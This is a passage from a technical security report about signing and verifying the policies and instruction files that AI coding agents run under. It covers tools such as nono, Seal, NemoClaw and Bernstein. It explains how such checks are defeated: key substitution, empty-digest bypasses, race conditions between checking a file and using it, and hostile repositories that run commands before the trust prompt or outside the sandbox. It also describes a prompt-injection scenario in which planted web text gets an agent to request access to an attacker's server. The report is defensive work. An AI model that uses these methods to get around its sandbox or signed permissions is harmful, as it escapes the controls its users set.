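LocalGPT has to keep its secret key on the machine it protects. With a signature, the protected machine needs only the public key pk, so Ana can keep the private key sk on a laptop while her agent runs on a server. A malicious program on the server then cannot seal an altered policy under her key.

This is less convenient, since Ana has to go back to her laptop for every edit. If she copies sk to the server, any program running under her account there may be able to sign, as with LocalGPT. Even if sk stays on the laptop, an attacker can try to make the server accept a different public key.

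### Key substitution and pinning

An attacker with level 2 access to the server cannot use sk, but can generate a new key pair, sk′ and pk′, and sign the altered policy m′ with that:

s′ = Sign(sk′, m′)

Verify(pk′, m′, s′) = valid

Verify(pk, m′, s′) = invalid

The result of verification depends on where the verifier gets the public key. Many formats store the signer's public key next to the signature for convenience. A verifier that trusts this copy uses the attacker's key pk′ and accepts the altered policy m′. This attack is called key substitution. Including the public key in the signed data, as CAR does, doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can sign pk′ together with m′.

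The verify command in agentsec, a tool that packages and signs extensions for AI agents, normally checks a package against a public key that the user supplies with `--pub`. With `--allow-embedded-key`, it uses the key in the signature file instead. agentsec's *Security Guarantees* warns that this proves only self-consistency and that nobody should use it for third-party extensions. The embedded key can still help catch a damaged download, because the damaged file no longer matches its signature.

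The defence is pinning, in which the verifier keeps its own record of the accepted key, separate from the files it checks, and rejects signatures made with any other key. Pinning does not establish whose key Ana has pinned. The signing keys agentsec currently uses are local development keys with no link to an identity, so she has to get the public key from the extension's author in some way she trusts.

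In the agent framework Nexo, the operator lists accepted signers in `trusted_keys.toml`. Nexo's *Signing & publishing your plugin* also describes a `--require-signature` option for operators who want only signed plugins. NVIDIA tells people who install signed skills to confirm that the certificate chain comes from the publisher they expect.

A verifier can also pin the first key it sees and flag any later change. This is called trust on first use, and the remote-login program SSH does it with server keys. It would protect Ana's policy from later substitution, but it would not help with the projects in TrustFall, because they are already hostile when the user first opens them.

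### Signing through Sigstore

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* discusses the problems that pinning one key for years creates for agent cards, which are files that describe an agent and its tools to other software. If someone steals the private key, everything it ever signed becomes suspect. If the owner loses it, releases stop. Replacing a key also takes a lot of work, and Red Hat thinks most teams faced with that work don't sign.

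Sigstore lets the verifier pin an identity instead of a key. Its "keyless" signing does use keys, but only briefly:

1. The signer's software generates a temporary key pair, skₜ and pkₜ.
2. The signer logs in to an identity provider. An automated build uses the identity that its build service gives it.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate c, which links the identity to pkₜ for a short period.
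4. The software signs the file with skₜ and records the signature in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but is designed to reveal any change to old ones.
5. The software discards skₜ.

In symbols:

c = Sign(sk_CA, (identity, pkₜ, period))

s = Sign(skₜ, m)

Here sk_CA is the authority's private key. The verifier checks c with the authority's public key and s with pkₜ. It also checks the proof that the signature is in the log and confirms that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. It must then compare the identity in c with the identities it accepts. Without this comparison, key substitution works again, because an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own identity.

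For example, in Nexo's *Verifying releases*, each certificate is valid for 10 minutes, and the signature identifies the code repository, the workflow file (a script that a build service such as GitHub Actions runs automatically) and the commit it built from. Someone who recovered skₜ a day later could not use it, because the new signature would fall outside the 10 minutes. SUSE's *Secure supply chain* presents the same method for policies that build pipelines produce automatically, where managing a long-lived key is awkward.

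The public log helps the owner of an identity discover misuse. If an attacker takes over Ana's login and signs a policy with it, the log will contain an entry that she did not make. But she has to look for it, and until she does, the verifier will accept the attacker's policy.

Sigstore also changes the verifier's trust anchor, which must include Fulcio's certificates, Rekor's public keys and the list of accepted identities. The command-line tool aicr has a built-in starting root and keeps newer copies of the certificates and keys in a folder in the user's home directory. It verifies signatures offline and updates these copies only when the user asks. If a verifier trusts such a folder without checking its contents against the built-in root, a program that can write to the folder can replace the trust anchor.

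### nono's trust policies

The agent sandbox nono supports both stored keys and Sigstore. Its creator, Luke Hinds, built Sigstore at Red Hat and later co-founded nolabs, the company that develops nono. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes how nono uses the operating system's kernel to limit what an agent can do. The permissions are in a file called a profile, while a separate file, trust-policy.json, controls whose signatures nono accepts on the instruction files that agents read, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md.

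This invented example uses the fields defined in nono 0.39.0, with the identity provider's web address left out:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "includes": ["AGENTS.md", "CLAUDE.md"],
  "publishers": [
    { "name": "ana", "key_id": "nono-keystore:default" },
    {
      "name": "team",
      "issuer": "…",
      "repository": "example-org/agent-rules",
      "workflow": ".github/workflows/sign.yml",
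      "ref_pattern": "refs/tags/v*"
    }
  ],
  "blocklist": { "digests": [] },
  "enforcement": "deny"
}
```

A publisher is a signer whose files nono will accept. The first entry refers to a key stored on Ana's computer. The second accepts Sigstore signatures from one workflow in one repository, and only when the workflow runs on a version tag. Every field must match, and a certificate with an empty field never matches, even if the policy has a wildcard there.

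To sign with a stored key, nono computes the file's SHA-256 digest, puts it in a statement and signs the statement with ECDSA P-256, a common signature algorithm. It saves the result in Sigstore's file format, so both kinds of signature are stored in .bundle files. The bundle for a stored key includes the key's ID, but anyone could copy that label, so nono verifies the signature with a public key from the publisher's entry or, if the entry has none, from the computer's keystore.

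According to the documentation for nono 0.63.0, nono computes an instruction file's digest, looks it up in the blocklist, verifies the signature, and then looks for a matching publisher. It does not allow trust on first use for these files, so a new file needs a signature from a listed publisher the first time nono encounters it.

The blocklist can contain the digests of known malicious files and the identities of signers whom Ana no longer accepts. In nono 0.39.0, a file with a blocked digest stops the run whatever the policy's enforcement setting, but the digest check catches only exact copies. The enforcement setting controls what happens after any other failure. The default, "deny", blocks the file, while "warn" prints a warning and "audit" only records the result. The code treats a blocked signer like an unknown one, so the file still gets through under "warn" or "audit".

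Ana can have one trust policy for her user account and another in each project. When both exist, nono merges them. The table gives the merging rules in nono 0.11.0, and the comments in version 0.39.0 still describe the same rules.

| Part of the trust policy | How nono merges it | What a project's policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| File patterns | Combines both lists | Require signatures on more files |
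| Publishers | Combines both lists; if two share a name, keeps the user's | Add accepted signers |
| Blocklist | Combines both lists | Block more files and signers |
| Enforcement | Uses the stricter setting | Make enforcement stricter |

A project's policy cannot weaken the user's blocklist or enforcement setting, but it can add publishers, and the agent will accept instructions from each one. The comments therefore overstate the protection when they say that a project's policy cannot weaken the user's. NemoClaw's merging code raised a similar problem. To prevent this, nono would have to accept only the publishers listed in Ana's own policy, or ask her before adding one.

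### Who may sign the trust policy

nono 0.58.0 checks the trust policy's own signature only if the startup scan finds signed files in the project. The check confirms that the policy has not changed since it was signed, but does not compare the signer with a list of allowed signers. According to a comment in the code, this is deliberate. The trust policy defines which signers to trust, so no higher document exists to check it against. The user's acceptance of the first policy is the "bootstrap step", which the developers compare to SSH's record of known servers and to the root certificates that web browsers rely on.

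For a signature made with a stored key, nono looks up the public key in the local keystore, so a stranger's signature fails unless Ana has added the stranger's key. But nono accepts a Sigstore signature from any identity with a valid certificate and log entry, including a stranger's.

The developers' reasoning is sound for Ana's own trust policy. Any list of people allowed to sign it would also need protection, and so would the list above that one, so at some point the user has to accept something without a further check. Her policy is also in her configuration folder, and according to nolabs' *nono*, an agent started with a standard profile can read and write only the current directory. The agent therefore should not be able to replace the policy, but other programs running under her account could.

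The comparison with SSH supports a stricter design than nono's. SSH stores the key it accepted and warns the user if a different one appears. The policy check in nono 0.58.0 does not compare the signer with the previous version's signer. An attacker with level 2 access could replace Ana's policy with one signed under another Sigstore identity, and the check would pass. If nono stored the first signer's identity where the attacker could not write, and prompted Ana about any change of signer, she would still need to accept only once unless the signer changed.

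The reasoning is weaker for a project's trust policy, because Ana's own policy ranks above it and could list who may sign project policies. Currently, a hostile project can include a trust policy that its author signed through Sigstore and that names the author as a publisher. After the merge, the author's signature counts for the project's instruction files. If there is no user policy above the project policy, nono warns that the project policy is "not authoritative" but uses it anyway.

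NewReleases' *github always-further/nono v0.8.0* lists 0.65.0 as the latest release. The software is not yet at version 1.0, so these rules could still change. Users who rely on them should test whether their installed version accepts a policy signed by a stranger.

### Seal's signed permissions

Seal, Sealed Security's coding agent, signs the agent's permissions, which are in a file called seal.toml. The file is a policy in this report's sense, though the developers also call it a manifest. According to Seal's documentation, seal.toml defines which files the agent may read or write, which commands it may run and which network hosts those commands may contact. It also selects the sandbox and the language model.

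The agent runs inside a WebAssembly sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to files or the network. To do anything on the computer, it sends a request to a separate background program, the daemon. According to Sealed Security, the daemon checks every tool call against the allow and deny patterns in seal.toml. If the call passes, the daemon carries it out. Any command it starts runs in a second sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

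If Ana's ban on writing to her credentials folder were in seal.toml and an attacker removed it, the signature would no longer match and Sealed Security's daemon would refuse to start. LocalGPT instead drops the altered policy and keeps running without Ana's restrictions. Ana loses some working time when the daemon refuses to start, but the agent never gets more access. Like any signature, this one stops a level 2 attacker only if the daemon has pinned the key.

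The mathematics of a signature supports only the claim that whoever made it had the private key. This is narrower than Sealed Security's advertised claim that the agent's limits come from a "mathematical guarantee" and not from a policy or configuration file. The daemon and the two sandboxes have to keep the agent within the signed permissions, and they are ordinary software that can have bugs.

The signatures use Ed25519, another widely used algorithm. The signing code can use different kinds of key storage, including the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys.

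### Signatures obtained by persuasion

Seal lets the agent ask for new permissions while it is working, through prompts that modify seal.toml. The `allow_runtime_expansion` setting, described in Seal's *[security]*, controls this and is on by default. The documentation suggests turning it off for automated builds and unattended runs, which limits the agent to the permissions already signed.

Each such change to seal.toml needs a new signature, so a program that can use the private key presumably has to be available during the session. The user's approval is then the main protection against a bad change. Suppose text planted on a web page leads the model to request access to an attacker's server. Ana has approved a dozen reasonable requests that morning, and she approves this one too. The file now allows the attacker's server and has a valid signature, even though the attacker never saw the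 key.

For this reason, level 3 includes attackers who can use the signing key without reading it. Someone who steals the key can sign any number of policies on any computer until verifiers stop accepting it. An attacker who persuades Ana to sign gets only one policy at a time, and she may notice. But one policy with the right host in it may be enough, and it stays valid after the session ends.

In its overview of Seal, Sealed Security criticises other coding agents because their users click through approval prompts without reading them after a few sessions. Seal's prompt offers four answers, including separate ones for allowing something once and allowing it always, and lets the user narrow the permission before granting it. That should reduce the damage from a careless answer, though Ana still has to recognise a bad request. For a sensitive project, it is safer to turn off runtime changes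 and edit seal.toml between sessions, when no agent is waiting for an answer.

Attackers can also get signatures from programs. If a workflow signs whatever policy is on a repository's main branch, anyone who can get a change merged can get a policy signed, and the certificate will correctly name the team's workflow. The version-tag pattern in the nono example limits this to people who can create such tags. A wildcard in the workflow field would allow signatures from any workflow in the repository that can request a certificate.

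NVIDIA signs skills after scanning and review, so that the signer approves the exact folder that users will receive. For a policy, the signing program could compare the new version with the last signed one and list every permission the edit adds. It could sign automatically if the edit only removes access, and otherwise wait for a person's approval. SUSE's tools let several people sign the same policy. If the verifier required two signatures, an attacker would have to mislead both signers.

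### Where to keep the private key

How the key is stored affects whether an attacker can copy it, and whether they can get signatures without copying it. The table covers the case where malware is running under Ana's account on the computer where she signs.

| Storage | Can the malware copy the key? | Can it get a policy signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | Yes | Yes |
| Operating-system keychain | Sometimes, depending on the system's access rules | Often, while the keychain is unlocked |
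| Hardware key | Normally not | Yes, if the device needs no confirmation or Ana confirms the wrong request |
| Separate signing service | No | Only for requests that the service approves |

An ordinary file is simple and works everywhere. Encrypting it with a passphrase helps while Ana isn't signing, but malware can wait and capture the passphrase when she types it. A file may be acceptable on a computer that never runs agents or software from unknown sources.

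By default, nono stores its signing key in the macOS Keychain or, on Linux, the Secret Service. macOS can restrict a stored key to particular applications and ask the user before any other application reads it. On many Linux desktops, any program in the user's session can read stored secrets once the keychain is unlocked. Even where only nono can read the key, another program may be able to run nono's signing command, a weakness LocalGPT shares.

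The sandbox also has to block the agent from the keychain. NewReleases' *github always-further/nono v0.31.0* includes a fix that blocks access to keychain services on newer versions of macOS, and adds support for signing keys stored in ordinary files. Containers and servers without a desktop often have no keychain, so Ana would have to keep her key in a file there or sign through Sigstore, which doesn't require her to store a key.

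A hardware key is a small device that signs without releasing its private key. Many models require a touch for each signature, which stops malware from signing silently. But most have no screen to show what they are about to sign. If malware replaces the policy just before Ana touches the device, she signs the attacker's version. Reviewing and signing on a separate computer reduces this risk.

Hardware keys also break and get lost, so the owner needs a way to replace one without changing the trust anchor on every machine. Shyft's *Release Trust Infrastructure* describes a project that publishes Linux packages and uses two hardware-backed signing keys, both certified by a root key on an offline workstation. This design lets a verifier pin the root key and accept any signing key that the root has certified. If one device fails, the other can sign the next release, and the root key can certify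 a replacement.

A separate signing service keeps the key on another machine and signs on request. It can require a second person's approval, refuse policies that add certain permissions and keep a log that the agent's machine cannot edit. This suits a company better than a single user, because someone has to run the service and protect its login. Malware that steals Ana's login can still send requests in her name. Sigstore has the same weakness, since an attacker with her identity provider account can obtain new certificates at any time.

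## What the verifier decides at startup

Ana's signature protects the agent only if a verifier checks it and acts on the result. In the procedure below, the verifier starts with two lists of its own, one naming the files the agent needs and the other naming the signers the verifier accepts.

```
check(names, accepted_signers):
    read each named file; if one does not exist, return MISSING
    read the seal; if it is absent or empty, return UNSIGNED
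    parse the seal; if a field is absent or badly formed, return MALFORMED
    if the signer is not in accepted_signers, return UNTRUSTED
    if the signature fails with the key stored for that signer, return MISMATCHED
    if a file's digest differs from the signed one, return MISMATCHED
    return VALID

if check(names, accepted_signers) is VALID: start the agent with those files
otherwise: respond to the failure
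```

Both lists have to come from outside the folder that the verifier checks. If the verifier looked for seals only on the policies it found, an attacker could avoid the check by deleting a policy. A check that crashes or times out never returns VALID, so it also counts as a failure.

### Why failures need separate names

Each failure can have an innocent cause or a hostile one, and the right repair depends on which failure it was.

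| Outcome | Innocent cause | What an attacker may have done | What Ana should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | New installation, or the wrong folder | Deleted the policy to remove its restrictions | Restore the policy from her own copy |
| Unsigned | Ana has not signed the file yet | Deleted the seal | Compare the file with her last signed version |
| Malformed | An interrupted write, or a newer format | Damaged the seal in the hope of a lenient response | Copy the seal again from her laptop |
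| Untrusted | A colleague has a new key | Signed an altered policy with another key | Confirm the key with the colleague directly |
| Mismatched | Ana edited the file and forgot to sign it | Altered the policy | Review the differences before signing |

A single message such as "verification failed, please sign again" would be wrong in most of these cases. LocalGPT's six outcomes are more informative.

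The agent software Bernstein makes similar distinctions before it starts an MCP server. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* lists six verdicts, including separate ones for a missing signature, a bad signature and a correct signature from an untrusted publisher. An empty signature counts as unsigned. Bernstein rejects a malformed manifest before doing any cryptography. nono uses broader categories. In version 0.47.0, an unreadable file, a damaged bundle and a seal for a different file name all count as an "invalid signature" and differ only in the accompanying text.

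An attacker can often choose which failure the verifier reports. Someone with level 2 access who has altered policy.json can delete the seal, and the verifier will then report an unsigned file instead of a mismatch. If they delete the policy as well, it will report a missing file. A verifier that refuses mismatched files but accepts unsigned ones therefore gives no protection at level 2. Separate names for the failures help whoever makes the repair, but they don't justify treating some failures more leniently than others.

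### Refuse, fall back or warn

The table compares the usual responses to a failed check.

| Response | Security | Possible outage |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The altered policy never takes effect | All work stops, even after an honest mistake |
| Fall back to built-in limits | Good only if those limits are at least as strict as the policy | Tasks that need the policy's permissions fail |
| Warn and continue | The altered policy takes effect | None |

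Refusing to start, as Sealed Security's daemon does, is the safest choice for the agent's permissions, but it also lets anyone who can change one byte of the policy stop the agent. For a coding assistant this is a nuisance, because Ana is there to read the message. But an attacker might want to stop an agent that watches a company's servers overnight, so that agent needs an alert that reaches a person, and perhaps a second monitoring system that doesn't depend on the same policy.

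Built-in limits can keep such an agent partly working. In the example policy's terms, safe limits would allow no network hosts and writing only to one temporary folder. The agent could still read logs and prepare a report, but not send it. LocalGPT's built-in rules fall short of these limits.

If the verifier warns and continues, the agent may act before anyone reads the warning and decides what to do. Some software continues without a warning. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, NemoClaw restricts file access with Landlock, as LocalGPT does, but silently skips those rules on Linux kernels that don't support it. The container's own restrictions still apply, though they are less precise. Skipping the rules is separate from checking a seal, but it creates the same problem, because the agent runs without part of its policy even though the policy on disk is intact.

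Under nono's "deny" setting, one instruction file that fails verification stops the whole run, even if the other files pass. nono can skip named directories, which avoids failures over generated files but leaves those directories unchecked.

### NemoClaw's blueprint and the empty digest

NemoClaw checks the digest of a package called the blueprint before it builds the sandbox for OpenClaw. In the version that NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes, the blueprint contains a manifest with version and compatibility information, a Python program that sets up the sandbox, and the baseline policy for network and file access. The manifest also specifies the sandbox's container image by its SHA-256 digest, so verifying the blueprint indirectly protects the image too. This doesn't protect a custom image that a user builds locally.

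A plugin for OpenClaw's command line handles the launch in five steps:

1. Find the blueprint and check that its version is compatible with the installed software.
2. Compute the blueprint's digest and compare it with the expected value.
3. Plan which parts of the sandbox to create or update.
4. Apply the plan.
5. Report the result.

The order matters because the blueprint contains a program as well as settings. That program is running by the third step, so a later check could not undo what an altered version had done. A mismatch stops the launch before NemoClaw creates any sandbox resources, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* (2026).

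The title's "tamper-proof" promises more than a digest can deliver by itself, since the protection depends on where the expected value is stored.

A pull request to the NemoClaw project reported a simpler problem: when the digest field was empty, the code skipped the comparison and the launch went ahead. An attacker who could blank the field would not even need to compute a new digest. The mistake is easy to make, because developers may leave such a field blank while a package is still changing and write the check to allow for that. The first line below has the flaw, and the second avoids it:

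```
if expected is not empty and expected ≠ actual: stop
if expected is not 64 hexadecimal digits or expected ≠ actual: stop
```

A hexadecimal SHA-256 digest always has 64 digits, so the second line rejects a blank or shortened value without a special case. A test should cover the blank field, because tests with a correct digest and a wrong one would both pass even with the flawed line.

NVIDIA later rewrote the blueprint's setup program in TypeScript and moved it into the plugin. Its description of the new version still lists digest verification as a launch step, but the list of source files no longer includes verify.ts, which used to perform it. The check may have moved to another file or disappeared in the rewrite. It would be worth launching a test blueprint with the field blank before relying on the check. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) still called NemoClaw alpha software that was not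 ready for production.

Bernstein has a related gap. It compares an MCP server's files with the digest in the signed manifest only if the manifest contains a digest and the calling code supplies the files. A publisher can omit the digest and still get an "ok" verdict, though an attacker can't remove one without breaking the signature. Without a digest, the signature authenticates the server's name, version and publisher, but the code can change without affecting the verdict. A strict verifier would require the digest.

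NemoClaw also stores a SHA-256 digest of openclaw.json and deliberately ignores a mismatch by default. The agent's user account owns both files, so the agent could change them together. Enforcing the digest would add little security and stop the sandbox after legitimate changes. When an operator locks the configuration with the "shields up" command, the administrator account takes ownership of the digest and the file becomes read-only. From then on, NemoClaw won't start if the digest doesn't match. NVIDIA recommends the lock for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, because an agent that can write its own configuration could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server.

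### Files that do not exist yet

A startup check can examine only the files that exist when it runs. If the agent trusts a file name but no file with that name exists yet, a program may be able to create one later, and the agent may read it as if it had passed the check.

nono 0.47.0 deals with this differently on each operating system. Before it starts the agent, it searches the working directory for instruction files that match the patterns in the trust policy and verifies each one. On Linux, nono can also intercept the agent's attempts to open files, so it verifies a new instruction file when the agent first opens it. It therefore doesn't require every file to exist at startup.

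On macOS, nono has no such interception. If the trust policy names a specific file, such as AGENTS.md, and that file doesn't exist, nono refuses to start under "deny" and prints a warning under the weaker settings. Ana has to create and sign the file or remove its name from the policy. Wildcard patterns such as `SKILLS*` are less strict. They match only files present at startup, and nono warns that it will not verify matching files that appear during the session. On a Mac, Ana should therefore use exact names for any file that matters.

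If the trust policy itself is missing, nono uses a default policy, described as empty in one of its tests. When a policy has no file patterns, the scan checks nothing unless the folder contains a bundle that covers several files. Deleting Ana's trust policy would therefore probably turn off most of the scan without causing a failure. A setting that requires a trust policy to exist would prevent this.

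Claude Code had a more serious flaw involving a missing file. According to *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Claude Code's Linux sandbox made one project settings file read-only but didn't protect another, .claude/settings.json, if it didn't exist at startup. Because the folder was writable, malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add hooks to it. At the next start, Claude Code would run those hooks outside the sandbox with the user's privileges. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. GitHub rated its severity 7.7 out of 10, and the database published the entry on February 6, 2026.

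The sandbox protected existing files, but it also needed to protect the names of files that didn't exist yet. A seal can help if the signed list also records which files should be absent. Suppose Ana's list L records .claude/settings.json as absent. A verifier that checks L before Claude Code restarts would find the new file and stop. A strict directory seal has the same effect for every name in the folder. Malicious code could still create the file, but either seal can prevent the hooks from running at the next start.

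### Checking before the configuration can act

The verifier must finish checking the files before the agent does anything they can influence. Several coding agents have failed to ensure this because they started a helper program or chose a permission mode too early.

In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes the common cause. Git, the version control program, has a performance setting that specifies a command for finding out which files have changed. Git reads this setting from the repository's configuration and runs the command. Coding agents run Git at startup to learn the current branch and any recent changes, so opening a hostile project could run the attacker's command with the user's rights, outside the agent's sandbox.

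This happened before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, before the user logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. OpenAI published three vulnerability records for the same kind of flaw in Codex. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) reported that four of Manifold's findings were still unpatched on September 3.

For this attack to work, the victim has to receive the whole repository folder, such as in a zip file or on a shared drive. Cloning the hostile repository isn't enough because, as GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) points out, cloning over the usual protocols doesn't copy its local Git configuration.

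A seal on the agent's policy would not reveal the hostile Git setting, which is in a different file. Even a seal on the whole folder may miss it, since signing tools commonly exclude the .git folder, as IBM's instructions do. Avoiding Git in untrusted folders prevents the attack, as does overriding every setting that can run a command. The verifier must follow the same rule, because using Git to list the files it is about to check could trigger the attack.

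Fixing one such setting at a time has not worked well. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes an earlier version of the problem. Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code 2.0.34 by no longer checking the repository's status before the user approved the trust prompt, but Claude Code was on Manifold's list in 2026. GitLab found that each agent's developers tend to fix only the gap that caused its last incident. DeepSeek-Reasonix had a remaining gap, identified in a code comment, that let a hostile repository run a command when a developer viewed a file's changes.

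A similar flaw in Cursor's command-line agent did affect cloned repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the flaw was in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the project. A repository could run a command before the trust question appeared, and could run it outside the sandbox even if the user had enabled sandboxing. Manifold reported the flaw on July 20, and Cursor changed the behaviour three days later. Cursor classified the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

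A project's settings can also affect the check directly. Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the project's settings, then decided whether to show the trust prompt. A malicious repository could suppress the prompt by selecting a permissive mode, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026). A verifier can avoid this by reading its own settings only from sources that the project cannot write to.

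Datadog Security Labs found that after the user trusts a folder, Codex starts the project's local MCP servers before its hooks, and that only the hooks get a second review. A hostile project can therefore avoid the digest check on hooks by putting its command in a server definition.

The simplest way to get the order right is to run the verifier in a separate program that starts the agent only after the check succeeds, as nono does. A verifier that runs as a hook or plug-in inside the agent may start too late, and the configuration it is meant to check could turn it off.

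### Warning first and refusing later

Most existing policies and tools have no seals, so a new verifier that refused every unsigned file would block a lot of legitimate work. Developers therefore often begin with warnings, as CAR did with its signed manifests.

Bernstein refuses unsigned MCP servers by default in new environments but only warns on the first run in an existing one. Until an operator turns on strict checking, Bernstein logs and counts every exception. The operator can sign the remaining servers and turn on strict checking once the count stops rising.

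Signatures do not protect the servers during this period. Bernstein's warn-only mode also loads servers with bad signatures or untrusted publishers, and even servers in which its separate code scanner finds a critical problem. A single counter covers all signature failures, so one altered server is easy to overlook among many that are not yet signed. The individual verdicts distinguish the two cases, and operators should set an alert for bad signatures from the start.

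The transition would be safer if the verifier refused bad signatures from the start and accepted unsealed files only if they had no seal when the transition began. Ana could list those files in the verifier's settings and remove each one when she signs it. If an attacker then deleted the seal from a signed file, the verifier would refuse the file because it was no longer on the list. Files still on the list would remain as exposed as before, so Ana should start by signing the ones that grant the most access.

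The setting that determines whether the verifier warns or refuses needs protection too. Bernstein accepts unsigned servers if an environment variable or an entry in its configuration file allows them, and its refusal message lists both options. This helps an operator in an emergency, but a user in a hurry may turn off the check for every server to get one working. An attacker who can edit the configuration file can also turn it off. An exception for one server, with an expiry date and stored where the agent cannot write, would get that server running without disabling the check for the rest.

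## Changes made between the check and the use

A verifier checks the policy, and the agent reads or applies it later. If an attacker changes the file in between, the agent applies a policy that nobody signed, even though the verifier worked correctly. Programmers call this kind of flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

Suppose the verifier and Ana's agent each open policy.json separately at startup:

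| Time | Event | write_deny on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00.000 | The verifier reads the policy and finds the signature valid | Ana's credentials folder |
| 09:00:00.020 | The attacker replaces the policy | Empty |
| 09:00:00.050 | The agent reads the policy and applies it | Empty |
| 09:00:01.000 | The attacker puts the original back | Ana's credentials folder |

The attacker needs only level 1 access, because the seal and the keys don't change. Once the original is back, the next startup check also succeeds, and Ana has no reason to suspect anything.

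The mistake is old. A reader comment by arnout (2022) in *trusted_for() bounces off the merge window* quotes the Linux manual's warning that when a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it, the user can manipulate the file in the short interval between the two steps.

A gap of 50 milliseconds can be long enough to exploit, because an attacker can try again at every startup or slow the computer down. In 2004, two researchers proposed repeating the check K times. An attacker who wins one race with probability p would then win all K with probability pᴷ, which is tiny if p is well below 1. Other researchers defeated this defence a year later by arranging their files so that each check ran slowly, which kept p close to 1.

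### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

The strongest remedy is to read the file once and use the same bytes for both purposes. The first line below has the gap, and the last two avoid it:

```
if valid(read("policy.json"), seal): apply(read("policy.json"))

data = read("policy.json")
if valid(data, seal): apply(data)
```

If the agent uses the same bytes in memory that the verifier checked, an edit on disk has no effect until the next load. When the seal covers several files, the verifier has to read all of them into memory before it checks the signed list. A verifier that runs as a separate program must pass the agent those bytes rather than a file name, which would make the agent read the disk again. This is easy for a policy of a few kilobytes but harder for a skill folder, whose scripts open other files by name while they run.

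If the agent has to read the policy from disk, the verifier can open the file, hash it through the open handle and give the agent that handle. The handle keeps referring to the same file even if someone puts a different file under the old name. This stops an attacker from swapping the file after the check, but the attacker can still write new content into the existing file.

Making the policy file read-only can prevent changes between the check and the use, but it has to happen before the check. Unix checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the policy open for writing can keep writing to it after the permissions change. The folder needs protection too, or an attacker can replace the read-only file with a new one. A program running under the file owner's account can also make the file writable again, unless the operating system prevents that account from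 changing the file's permissions.

In 2025, Linux kernel developers discussed a flag that would block writes to a file while a program is using it. They compared it to Windows, where a program can open a file so that other programs can only read it (Openwall, 2025). Linux once had a similar option for files mapped into memory, but the developers removed it for security reasons. The drawback of such a lock for policies is that any program allowed to read the file might be able to stop Ana from updating it.

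Linux can also detect these conflicts with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which records the digests of files as programs use them. In another kernel thread, archived by Openwall (2025), a developer explained that IMA handles cases where an attacker replaces a script after verification, because it checks for conflicting access whenever a program opens a regular file. IMA's measurements only record the conflict, so someone still has to act on it.

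The weakest remedy is to check again at each reload or at the start of each task. This limits how long an altered policy stays in force but leaves a gap after every check. An agent that reloads its settings mid-session, as Copilot did, needs a full check at each reload anyway. If that check fails, the agent can keep working under the last verified policy, which it still has in memory. The verifier should also alert Ana, because she may have tightened the policy and forgotten to sign it, which would leave the looser version in force.

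### nono's interceptor

nono checks instruction files at startup and, on Linux, again when the agent tries to open them. The code for this second stage, in *nono-cli 0.64.0*, handles each request as follows:

1. Compare the file's path with the patterns in the trust policy. If none matches, leave the request to the normal approval process.
2. Look for an earlier result in a cache.
3. If there is no usable result, compute the file's digest, verify its signature and store the outcome.
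4. If the outcome allows access, pass the digest to the code that opens the file, which hashes the opened file and compares the two.

If verification fails, nono refuses access without asking the user, so a tired user cannot approve the file by mistake.

The cache has one entry per path. Each entry holds the file's inode number (which identifies it within its file system), its modification time in nanoseconds, its size and the outcome of the last check. For a verified file, the outcome includes the publisher's name and the SHA-256 digest. If the inode number, modification time or size has changed since that check, nono ignores the entry and verifies the file again.

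nono does not hash the file again at each cache lookup. According to a comment in the code, that would make a lookup as expensive as a full verification and defeat the purpose of the cache. The comment also calls the three recorded values "sufficient", which is too generous. A program that can write to a file can often change its content without changing its length, then set the modification time back. The inode, time and size would all match, and the cache would still report the file as verified.

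The opened file no longer matches the stored digest, so nono detects the change at step 4. This protection comes from the second hash and would be lost if someone removed that hash as a duplicate. The cache only saves nono from verifying the signature again. The description above the lookup function adds to the confusion because it incorrectly describes the function as comparing digests.

The cache has a side effect under the "warn" and "audit" settings. The first time the agent requests an unsigned file, nono allows it but records a failure. If the agent requests the unchanged file again, nono finds that record and refuses. One of nono's tests makes two such requests under "warn" but does not check whether the second succeeds. The error is safe because it refuses access, but it could confuse a user whose agent can read a file only once.

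A smaller gap remains after step 4. To save memory, nono hashes files in 8 KiB pieces and keeps only the digest, so the agent then reads the file from disk. A program that writes into the same file after the second hash could change what the agent reads. Giving the agent a private copy of the hashed bytes would close this gap.

On macOS, nono cannot intercept file openings, so the startup scan is the last time it checks an instruction file. It restricts the agent with Apple's Seatbelt, as it does with Landlock on Linux. Seatbelt can stop the agent from writing to a verified file if the sandbox rules forbid it. Those rules do not apply to programs outside the sandbox, such as Ana's editor or malware running under her account, so nono would not detect a change by one of these programs until the next startup scan.

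### Plugins pinned to a commit

The same mistake can occur when an agent downloads files. Git identifies each commit, or saved version of a project, by a hash of its content and history. A plugin marketplace can therefore also pin a plugin by recording the hash of the commit it reviewed, and the agent should then install exactly that version.

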